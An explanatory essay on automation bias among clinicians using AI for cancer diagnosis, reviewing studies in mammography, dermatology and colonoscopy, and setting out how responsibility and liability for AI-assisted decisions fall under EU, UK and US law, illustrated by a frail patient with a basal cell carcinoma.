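Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason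 to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but real products make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in an ordinary clinic.

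Software can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten NHS breast-screening readers to assess 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had a median of 14 years in the job.

The same readers handled false alarms better with AI. They correctly cleared 39% of the harmless cases that the software had flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone, so they weren't simply copying the software. A flag gives readers something to examine and reject, but they may look less carefully when nothing is flagged.

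A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also suggests that experience protects doctors from being misled by false alarms. When software wrongly marked a bulging artery, the share of readings that inexperienced doctors called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced doctors, it stayed at 63.3%. Each group had only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a smaller effect on the experts.

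### Wrong advice about skin

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), the largest of the skin experiments, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Each diagnosed pictures of skin lesions alone and then with AI support. When the software gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When the researchers altered some of the results so that the software favoured a wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%. Doctors at every level of experience were susceptible.

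When the software disagreed with them, experts changed their diagnosis 29.8% of the time if they had been confident in it and 53.9% of the time if they hadn't. The least experienced people tended to change theirs even when they had been confident.

Language models can mislead doctors with their references as well as their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall this helped, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

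When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, she gave up her correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if she thought at least one source supported the model, but in only 2 of 25 if she thought none did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking the references, as a careful reviewer should, doesn't always protect against a wrong answer.

A doctor may also make the same mistake as the software without being influenced by it. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that doctors were less accurate on skin images that AI had misclassified. Dermatologists agreed with each other less about those images. Their agreement was 0.275, compared with 0.456 for other images, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

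A doctor's second read is weaker than it appears when the doctor and the software tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose the software misses 5 of 100 melanomas and a doctor working alone misses 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, the doctor would miss about a tenth of the software's five, so only one melanoma in 200 would get past both. But if those five were hard for everyone and the doctor missed half of them, five in 200 would get past both.

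### Whether anyone has tested treatment decisions

These experiments are mainly about diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) came closer to treatment by testing what doctors would do next. Twenty trainee radiologists read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They chose between routine screening, an early repeat scan, more imaging and a biopsy.

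| Trainees | Correct next step, estimate right | Correct next step, estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Last two years | 90.7% | 89.3% |

A wrong estimate made junior trainees 32 percentage points less accurate in choosing the next step and about 19 points less accurate in their BI-RADS ratings. So it may be easier to change what a junior doctor does than what she thinks she is looking at. Each group had only ten trainees, so the finding needs to be replicated.

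In a small test by Tschandl and colleagues, dermatologists reviewed some of their own past cases with AI support, without knowing that they had managed them before. They switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no rise in wrong switches for malignant ones. AI can therefore prevent an operation by showing that a lesion is probably harmless. This wouldn't help A if her lesion is a BCC.

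Chanda and colleagues included questions about treatment, and the model improved accuracy on those too, but each question had one correct answer. None of these studies tested whether a correct flag makes doctors more likely to treat frail patients who would be better off untreated. The Age Gap trial showed that a decision tool can change which treatment older women with breast cancer receive, but didn't test what happens when the tool is wrong.

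### Losing the skill to disagree

The main evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out adenomas. The Hospitalist reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the software. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

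A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the software may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier.

A more recent Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

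| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The study can't rule out a small loss, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six people. The possible loss of skill therefore justifies occasionally testing doctors without AI, but not yet taking AI away from them.

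Dermatologists may face a different problem when software discharges the easy cases, because they will then see a higher proportion of cancers and fewer ordinary harmless lesions to compare them with. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting cases this way could change a radiologist's threshold for calling something suspicious without the radiologist noticing.

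### From a flag to an operation

A flag on A's lesion could lead to surgery through a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable to the person taking it.

| Step | How it pushes towards treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent label | DERM gives the more serious label when a lesion crosses two thresholds | Evidence: it labelled 21 of 46 BCCs as melanoma or SCC in the London study |
| Biopsy | A flag makes doctors more willing to take one | Some evidence, from a survey and simulations |
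| Target date | Staff hurry to diagnose the lesion within 28 days and don't stop to ask whether A needs a diagnosis | Inference |
| Default booking | Someone has to cancel surgery instead of choosing it | Inference |
| Worried family | A's daughter asks for the cancer to come out | Inference, though the word "cancer" does frighten many patients |
| Treatment | Doctors usually treat a BCC once they have diagnosed it | Evidence, but from before clinics used AI: about 97% of tumours in Linos's first study |

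In the survey reported in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign if AI suggested it was cancer. If AI suggested that a lesion was benign when they had suspected cancer, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. That is a sensible way to avoid missing melanomas, but it means that AI advice could add more biopsies than it prevents. Doctors may also act differently from how they say they would, as the seven switches to monitoring suggest.

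NICE reports that a few NHS staff using DERM also worried that it labels low-risk lesions as high-risk and could increase biopsies. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, which followed 1,230 lesions from an AI assessment into specialist clinics, explains how this can happen. Software may give a lesion a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, but still label it melanoma for safety, and the dermatologist sees only the label. In that study, the AI's diagnosis matched the pathologist's in 28.6% of cases.

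No study described here has followed patients along the whole path, but the steps can have a large combined effect without each being very persuasive. Suppose 100 patients like A are flagged, and nine in ten of those remaining continue at each of four later steps. About 66 would have an operation, even if everyone involved assumed somebody else had decided it was worthwhile.

### When human review lowers accuracy

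A doctor's review doesn't always improve on the software's decisions. Second readers overturned many of DERM's proposed discharges but found few cancers by doing so. NICE expects DERM with a clinician's review to rule out cancer in a smaller share of harmless lesions than DERM alone.

The reviewer's experience also matters. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of 1,117 skin cases in which the best AI model was right 72.2% of the time. Doctors with more than ten years' experience averaged 74.2%, but those with less than three averaged 68.2%. If a hospital let its least experienced doctors overrule that model whenever they disagreed with it, the results could easily be worse than the model's alone.

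Doctors with access to AI can perform much worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't show why the doctors gained so little, and six written cases are a narrow test.

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which combined 12 studies, found that clinicians at every level of training did better with AI, though dermatologists gained least. This is good evidence for giving doctors AI, but a hospital considering whether to drop the second read needs to know whether AI always does better with a doctor than alone, and the finding isn't evidence of that.

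A hospital should keep a doctor's review before discharging patients with apparently benign lesions only if the review finds enough missed cancers to justify the extra appointments. Experienced dermatologists checking borderline cases and a random sample might do more good than junior doctors checking everyone.

Even a perfect label would not settle whether A should have surgery, so evidence that AI can safely discharge some patients alone is not evidence that it can choose treatment alone. A doctor's signature is not enough to make a treatment decision a good one either. If he approves the plan from the same photograph and referral letter that the software used, he adds little to the decision.

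### Testing the remedies

A doctor could record her own opinion before she sees the AI result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining independent judgements from the doctor and the software instead of showing one to the other. Its data include dermatologists' decisions about whether to biopsy skin lesions.

But judging a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop doctors from changing a correct answer afterwards. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had all written down their own answers first, and so had those in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a study of AI that uses sound to assess diseases of the voice box. When doctors in the voice-box study had been right and the software was wrong, they switched to its answer in 24 of 102 cases.

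The better reason to record a first opinion is that it makes such changes visible. A hospital could also send disagreements to a second doctor instead of asking the first to reconsider. The main drawback of recording a first opinion is that the doctor has to think through every case from the start, which loses some of the time AI was expected to save. For A, the doctor should record whether she thinks treatment is worthwhile, as well as what she thinks the lesion is.

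Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the North American radiology society, that software should show the probability of each result. This is easy to add if the software already calculates the probabilities. Seeing "BCC 70%, benign 25%, melanoma 5%" instead of "melanoma" would help A's dermatologist.

Tschandl and colleagues' results partly support this idea. Diagnosis improved when people saw seven separate probabilities, but not when they saw a single probability of cancer. Showing similar pictures with known diagnoses didn't help either, and took 16.5 seconds per case compared with 4.6 for the probabilities. However, the seven probabilities misled people when the researchers altered them. A precise percentage may make a wrong answer look more trustworthy than it should.

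Warning users about AI mistakes also takes little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from AI, but its participants were 175 students pretending to be clinicians. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received faulty advice in half of their cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

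The screen that shows A's dermatologist the AI label could also show the patient's frailty and goals of care, such as "advanced dementia, needs help with all care except eating, distressed by dressings, daughter wants to avoid hospital". This is the main information he lacks, and it should help more with a treatment decision than a better probability would.

The evidence is indirect and comes from the chemotherapy trials. Geriatric assessment reduced severe side effects in those trials, but doctors in GAIN who were only given the results rarely acted on them. The screen should therefore show a question that the doctor has to answer, such as "Why would treatment help this patient?"

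Somebody has to collect the information. Working out a Katz score takes two minutes, but a useful conversation with A's daughter might take fifteen. For someone like B, the entry should also record what he can do, so that a frailty label doesn't count against him.

None of these experiments tested whether protecting time for longer appointments leads to better decisions about frail patients, but a three-minute slot seems too short for a doctor to ring a care home.

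Hospitals may be able to find the extra time for older patients. In the study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, AI saved clinicians an estimated 2,851 hours. If one patient in eight was 80 or over, giving each of them an extra 20 minutes would take about 350 hours, or 12% of the time saved. Hospitals may prefer to use all the saved time to shorten the queue, so a manager would have to reserve these appointments in advance.

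Sánchez proposes monitoring how often doctors disagree with AI, but says the idea still needs testing. An audit should also include cases where they agreed, because automation bias can lead doctors to agree with AI when it is wrong. Every three months, a senior dermatologist could review 50 agreements and 50 disagreements, which would take her about eight hours at five minutes a case. She would need to know what happened to the patients, since a doctor who disagreed with the AI may have been wrong.

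### Measures of whether review is real

Clinics could start with measures that are simple to count, as long as nobody turns them into targets.

| Measure | Possible sign of a formality | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost no changes to the AI result | The software may usually be right |
| Time per case | Many difficult cases closed within seconds | A slow review can still be a poor one |
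| Frail patients offered no treatment | The same share as among fit patients | The frail patients may have had worse tumours |

The override rate is most useful when the clinic knows which AI results were wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were initially wrong accepted correct advice 64% of the time, while those who were initially right accepted wrong advice 35% of the time. In the voice-box study, the figures were 39% and 24%. A wider gap means doctors are better at telling good advice from bad. A hospital could measure this by adding 20 practice cases with deliberately wrong labels, provided it kept them out of real patients' records.

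How often doctors override the software doesn't capture all of its influence on them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and an audit of their ratings would not show that change.

Time per case should be compared between similar patients. Twenty seconds may be plenty for an obviously harmless mole. But a doctor who took twenty seconds to decide to operate on A could not have spoken to anyone who knows her in that time, though the doctor might have used a record of an earlier conversation.

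The share of frail patients offered no treatment is the most relevant of the three for people like A. In Linos's first study, that share was almost the same for people with a limited life expectancy as for patients overall. A clinic that finds the same today is probably giving frailty little weight in its decisions. The clinic should count offers separately from choices, because a patient who hears about waiting and chooses surgery has still had a real choice.

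Nobody knows the right share, and a target could lead doctors to leave someone like B untreated. If the figure looks odd, a senior doctor could read 20 of the records and check whether each includes a reason specific to the patient, which "Aged 92, BCC, for excision" does not.

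## Keeping a named doctor responsible

A doctor who leaves a cancer untreated normally has to explain the decision to the patient, defend it to the professional regulator if someone complains, and face a negligence claim if the doctor was careless. AI can separate these responsibilities, so that software makes the decision and the hospital pays for mistakes, but the patient has nobody to ask about it. Laws in the EU, the UK and the US deal mainly with product safety and compensation, so clinics need their own procedure to ensure that someone answers to the patient.

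### Four kinds of responsibility

Whoever makes a decision chooses what happens next. Whoever answers for it can give the patient reasons and has the authority to change the plan. Professional discipline is the power of a licensing body, such as the UK's General Medical Council (GMC), to restrict a doctor's practice or strike him off. Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation for harm. In an NHS clinic that uses DERM, they fall roughly as follows:

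| | Software discharges a patient | Software flags a lesion | A doctor chooses to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision | The software, with thresholds that people chose | The dermatologist who reviews the case, with the patient's consent | The patient, or the doctor in her best interests |
| Answers to the patient | Nobody, unless the hospital names someone | The same dermatologist | The doctor who agreed the plan, until another takes over |
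| Faces discipline | Doctors who set up or supervise the service, if they did it badly | The same dermatologist | The same doctor |
| Pays compensation | The hospital if it was negligent, and possibly the company | Usually the hospital, if the dermatologist was negligent | Usually the doctor's employer or an NHS scheme, if the doctor was negligent |

When DERM discharges a patient alone, as in the first column, no clinician has looked at the case. The hospital could put the name and phone number of the clinician who runs the service on the discharge letter. That clinician couldn't explain why the software cleared a particular mole, but could say how often the software is wrong and arrange for someone to look at the mole.

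A second read can also leave the patient unsure which doctor to ask. According to NICE, hospitals can pay Skin Analytics £17 per case for a review by the company's own dermatologist. The contract should then state whether that dermatologist or one at the hospital is responsible to the patient.

### The rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats software like DERM as high-risk because an independent body has to assess it before sale. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. But the Act doesn't require a doctor to check every result. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, but there is no similar rule for AI that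 flags cancer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a cancer that grows as slowly as BCC. The requirement for support could prove important, because a dermatologist with three minutes per case has the competence and authority to overrule the system's label but arguably lacks the support.

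None of this yet binds hospitals that use cancer software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where medical device rules already give equal protection, and can then limit some of the Act's requirements. It could limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals' duties look less likely to be reduced than companies' duties.

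The Commission had proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements altogether, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that exemption in May 2026.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. For decisions that use health data, the main exception is explicit consent, and even then the patient can ask for a human to intervene. Discharge from an urgent cancer pathway probably counts as a significant effect. A can't give explicit consent, so a hospital would be wise to have a clinician review any result that might lead to her discharge.

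A decision may still count as automated under the GDPR even if a doctor signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might treat an AI's cancer flag the same way if doctors almost always followed it, though this is untested. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in summer 2026.

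The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the company. It covers software and AI that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. A patient must show that the software was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it doesn't. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Countries must also write the directive into their own law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

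The directive will help more with missed cancers than with overtreatment. But one missed melanoma doesn't prove the software is defective, because no test finds every melanoma. If the software correctly labels A's lesion as a BCC and a surgeon then performs an operation she didn't need, the software has worked as intended, so her claim would be against the surgeon or the hospital.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depend on proving that someone was at fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still arguing about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

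### The rules in the UK

DERM is a medical device under UK law and holds a European certificate in class III, the highest risk class. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supervises devices on sale and can act against unsafe ones. Regulatory approval applies to the product and does not cover whether a particular patient should have an operation.

*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that NHS England's guidance on AI requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and that this person may be legally accountable for it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with letting software discharge patients on its own, which NICE now permits under conditions. A hospital that lets DERM work autonomously should record who approved this and which clinician supervises it. NHS safety standards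 already require hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the risks of health software, but the role doesn't normally include talking to patients.

The GMC's *Good medical practice* requires doctors, whether or not they use AI, to work within their competence, keep clear records and be open with patients when something goes wrong. When their part in a patient's care ends, they must check, where practical, that a named clinician or team has taken over. This duty falls on doctors, so it offers little protection to a patient sent home by software before any hospital doctor was involved.

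The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the new rule, a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". If a doctor approves every label within seconds, that may not count as meaningful involvement.

In a negligence claim, the court applies the Bolam test, which considers whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* applies this test to AI tools. That body doesn't have to be a majority, though a judge can reject its view if it is illogical. This should reassure a doctor who leaves A's lesion alone. Guidelines still favour treating BCCs, but specialists have published reasons for waiting in patients like her, and a court could find those reasons sound.

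Patients in England would find it harder to sue the company, because the 1987 law on defective products appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to change the law.

### The rules in the United States

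Software that analyses medical images is a medical device under US law, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that flag skin lesions. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if it doesn't analyse images and the clinician can check the basis for its advice. A program that read A's notes and listed her options might therefore reach clinics without FDA review.

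In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such programs. It now generally tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A frail patient with a small basal cell carcinoma usually has at least two appropriate options, so a program that recommended only removal probably wouldn't qualify.

State malpractice law, not the FDA, regulates doctors' decisions. A patient who sues usually has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused harm. Some states have added rules on AI. Texas requires practitioners who use it to help with a diagnosis or treatment recommendation to review the records it creates and tell the patient they used it. A California health insurer must have a licensed clinician, not AI alone, make any decision that a treatment is medically unnecessary. These laws keep a person involved,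 but they don't ensure that A's daughter has a particular person to call.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor who wrongly overrules AI may be blamed more than one who makes the same mistake without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who were being sued, one who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist when AI had found the problem than when AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame.

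The same team then tested whether people would judge a radiologist less harshly if she worked differently. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI result, compared with 53% when she looked at it both before and after. She made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were judging how carefully she had worked.

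This is another reason for doctors to record a first opinion before they see the AI result, although more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who did so.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that the risk of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result.

Both experiments concerned missed diagnoses. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, is an earlier experiment about treatment decisions. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly if he had accepted it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting it did not soften their judgment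 in the same way.

If software recommended removing A's lesion, a doctor who waited would be rejecting standard advice, which was the riskier choice in that experiment. However, the participants read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case as a real jury would. The findings are also weak evidence about England, where a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. No participant considered a doctor who had correctly diagnosed a slow-growing cancer and left it alone for good reasons.

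### Doctors as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that doctors may become "liability sinks", absorbing blame for AI. They criticise the usual arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or replaces it. The clinician often can't tell how the software reached its answer, or whether it is less accurate for patients like the one being treated. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before impact, yet a British court would probably hold the driver liable.

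The law makes it easier to sue the doctor than the company, because a claim against a doctor follows a familiar legal process and doesn't require expensive evidence about how the software works. A hospital has to pay for its employees' negligence, so the patient can also expect to get the money, but only if the court finds the doctor at fault. Even if that finding doesn't cost the doctor money, it could ruin his reputation, and some clinicians become depressed or even suicidal after harming a patient. The doctor or the hospital could try to recover part of the cost from the company, unless the contract rules that out.

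Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, makes a similar complaint in Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*. Both groups have an interest in the matter. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

The objection is strong for the software's label for A's lesion. A dermatologist with three minutes and one photograph can't do much about the software's mistakes, so it is unfair to hold him solely responsible for them. The objection is much weaker for the decision to leave the lesion alone. A's doctor bases that decision on what he learned from examining her and talking to her daughter, and he can explain all of it without knowing how the software works.

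Several proposals would spread the liability. Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham have suggested that clinicians and software companies share the risk through an insurance scheme for harm involving AI. *Accidental injustice* (Fotheringham and Smith, 2024) argues that this planning has to happen before hospitals adopt AI. Patients can also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, which could push managers to give reviewers enough time.

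These proposals could make compensation more reliable for patients. But patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over a needless flag, so a company that has to pay for missed cancers might lower its software's thresholds. The software would then flag more harmless or slow-growing lesions in people like A. Any shared scheme should take unnecessary operations into account too.

Lawton and colleagues also suggest that, instead of recommending a treatment, the software could predict the likely results of each option for the doctor and patient to discuss. They think doctors would be more willing to accept liability for decisions they understand and control. This would suit B well, because he could weigh the chance that waiting would lead to a larger operation. Someone would still have to pay when the predictions are wrong.

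A fair division of liability would make the company liable if its software is less accurate than advertised, and the hospital liable for its choice of thresholds, training and workloads. The doctor would be liable for how they used the result and for the treatment decision. Current law in England doesn't divide liability this neatly, but a hospital can approximate this division through its contracts and staffing.

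### A procedure for each handover

A clinic can make responsibility clear with four rules, none of which needs a change in the law.

The first step is to name the responsible clinician and keep that name in place until another clinician has accepted the patient. If patient A's GP asks a dermatologist for advice, the dermatologist is responsible for her advice, but the GP remains responsible for A. If A later needs hospital treatment, responsibility moves when a named dermatologist accepts the referral, which may be days after the GP sends it. If the GP retires, his practice has to name a successor. Naming "the dermatology team" isn't enough, because A's daughter can't ring a team and expect whoever answers to know why her mother's cancer is untreated.

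Next, the clinic should write down what software may do alone. For A, it could remind staff to take photographs and compare their measurements. It should not discharge her, book treatment or restart an urgent referral. If it flags the lesion again, the result should go to her GP, who knows about the plan.

The doctor must also give a reason specific to the patient, whether they decide to treat or to wait. If only waiting required a reason, operating would be less work and the rule would push doctors towards it. For B, the reason might be "The tumour is beside the eye. He is likely to live several years, and a later operation could involve the eyelid. He wants surgery once his wife's care is arranged."

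Every untreated lesion needs a review date and a reminder that goes to the responsible doctor. If that doctor doesn't act on the reminder within two weeks, it should go to whoever covers for them.

A full entry for A might look like this. The names and dates are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible doctor | Dr R. Owen, GP, from 7 December 2026. Dr L. Hart covers absences. |
| Lesion | Pink, pearly lump on back, 9 mm. Soft, not tender, not bleeding. Staff report little change in a year. Photograph with ruler attached. |
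| Diagnosis | Probable BCC, no biopsy. Dr N. Shah, dermatologist, reviewed dermoscopic pictures on 3 December and agrees. SCC unlikely but possible. |
| AI result | DERM, 26 November: "probable BCC". Dr Owen approved its use in her best interests. |
| Patient | Aged 92, advanced dementia. Needs help with all care except eating. Hits out when staff change dressings. Likely to live between a few months and two or three years. |
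| Capacity | Could not understand a simple explanation on 7 December. No advance decision and no attorney for health and welfare. |
| People consulted | Daughter, who visits weekly, says her mother hated fuss. Senior carer expects any wound to distress her. Both support waiting. |
| Options considered | Scraping, freezing, cream, excision, leaving it alone. |
| Decision and reason | Leave untreated, in her best interests. It causes no symptoms and will probably not trouble her in her lifetime. Any procedure would distress her now. |
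| Reasons to reassess | Bleeding or an unhealed sore: GP or nurse to see her within two weeks. Pain or constant itching: relieve it. Growth of more than 2 mm in three months or 4 mm in a year: ask Dr Shah to review the diagnosis. Daughter or staff can ask for a new decision at any time. |
| Next checks | Photograph on 18 January 2027, then every three months until December. Dr Owen to review the whole plan on 7 June 2027. |
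| Software | May send reminders and compare photographs. New flags go to Dr Owen. No automatic discharge, referral or booking. |

Few GPs will write this much about every small lesion. A note for a simpler case need only give the doctor's name, the likely diagnosis, the reason, the changes to watch for and the review date. The care home and A's daughter should both have a copy.

### If a watched lesion causes harm

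Dr Owen should explain to A's daughter what happened, even if the mistake was someone else's. Who was at fault, if anyone, depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who was probably at fault |
|---|---|
| The lesion bled, staff rang the GP and he treated it | Nobody |
| The lesion bled for two months and staff told no one | The care home |
| Staff reported the bleeding and the GP did nothing | The GP |
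| It was an SCC, and a careful dermatologist would have suspected this from the pictures | The dermatologist |
| Software cancelled the reviews and nobody noticed | The hospital or practice that used it, and possibly the company |

In the first case, Dr Owen and the daughter knew about the harm and accepted it as less bad than a procedure. A bad result doesn't make that decision negligent. In the others, a claimant would also have to show that the mistake made things worse. If the GP ignored the bleeding, A could have a claim for two months of soreness, but not for the scraping she would have needed anyway.

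A record made at the time helps a doctor show what he knew and why he chose to wait. Michael Barry and colleagues (2008) tested a similar idea with potential jurors in the United States, using an invented case in which a patient had not had a PSA test and later developed incurable prostate cancer. Participants were more likely to think the doctor had met the standard of care if his notes recorded a discussion of the test, and more likely still if the patient had used a decision aid. The study was small, but its doctor, like A's, faced blame for not acting.

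Washington State has put a similar idea into law. If a patient signs a form confirming that he and his doctor used a certified decision aid to decide together, a court presumes that he gave informed consent unless he has strong evidence that he didn't. This protects the doctor from a claim that he explained too little, but not from a claim that he carelessly got the diagnosis wrong.

English law has the same limit. The Mental Capacity Act protects clinicians who reasonably believe they are acting in a patient's best interests, but it doesn't excuse negligence. The daughter's agreement can't excuse it either, because she has no power to give up her mother's right to compensation. Her agreement is evidence that Dr Owen consulted the right person and took A's wishes seriously.

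B can accept a risk for himself. If his dermatologist explains that the tumour might grow towards his eye and he chooses to postpone surgery for six months, she isn't to blame if it does. But she must still offer him the checks they agreed on. If the clinic forgets to call him back and the tumour reaches his eyelid after a year, his agreement to wait six months doesn't excuse the longer delay.
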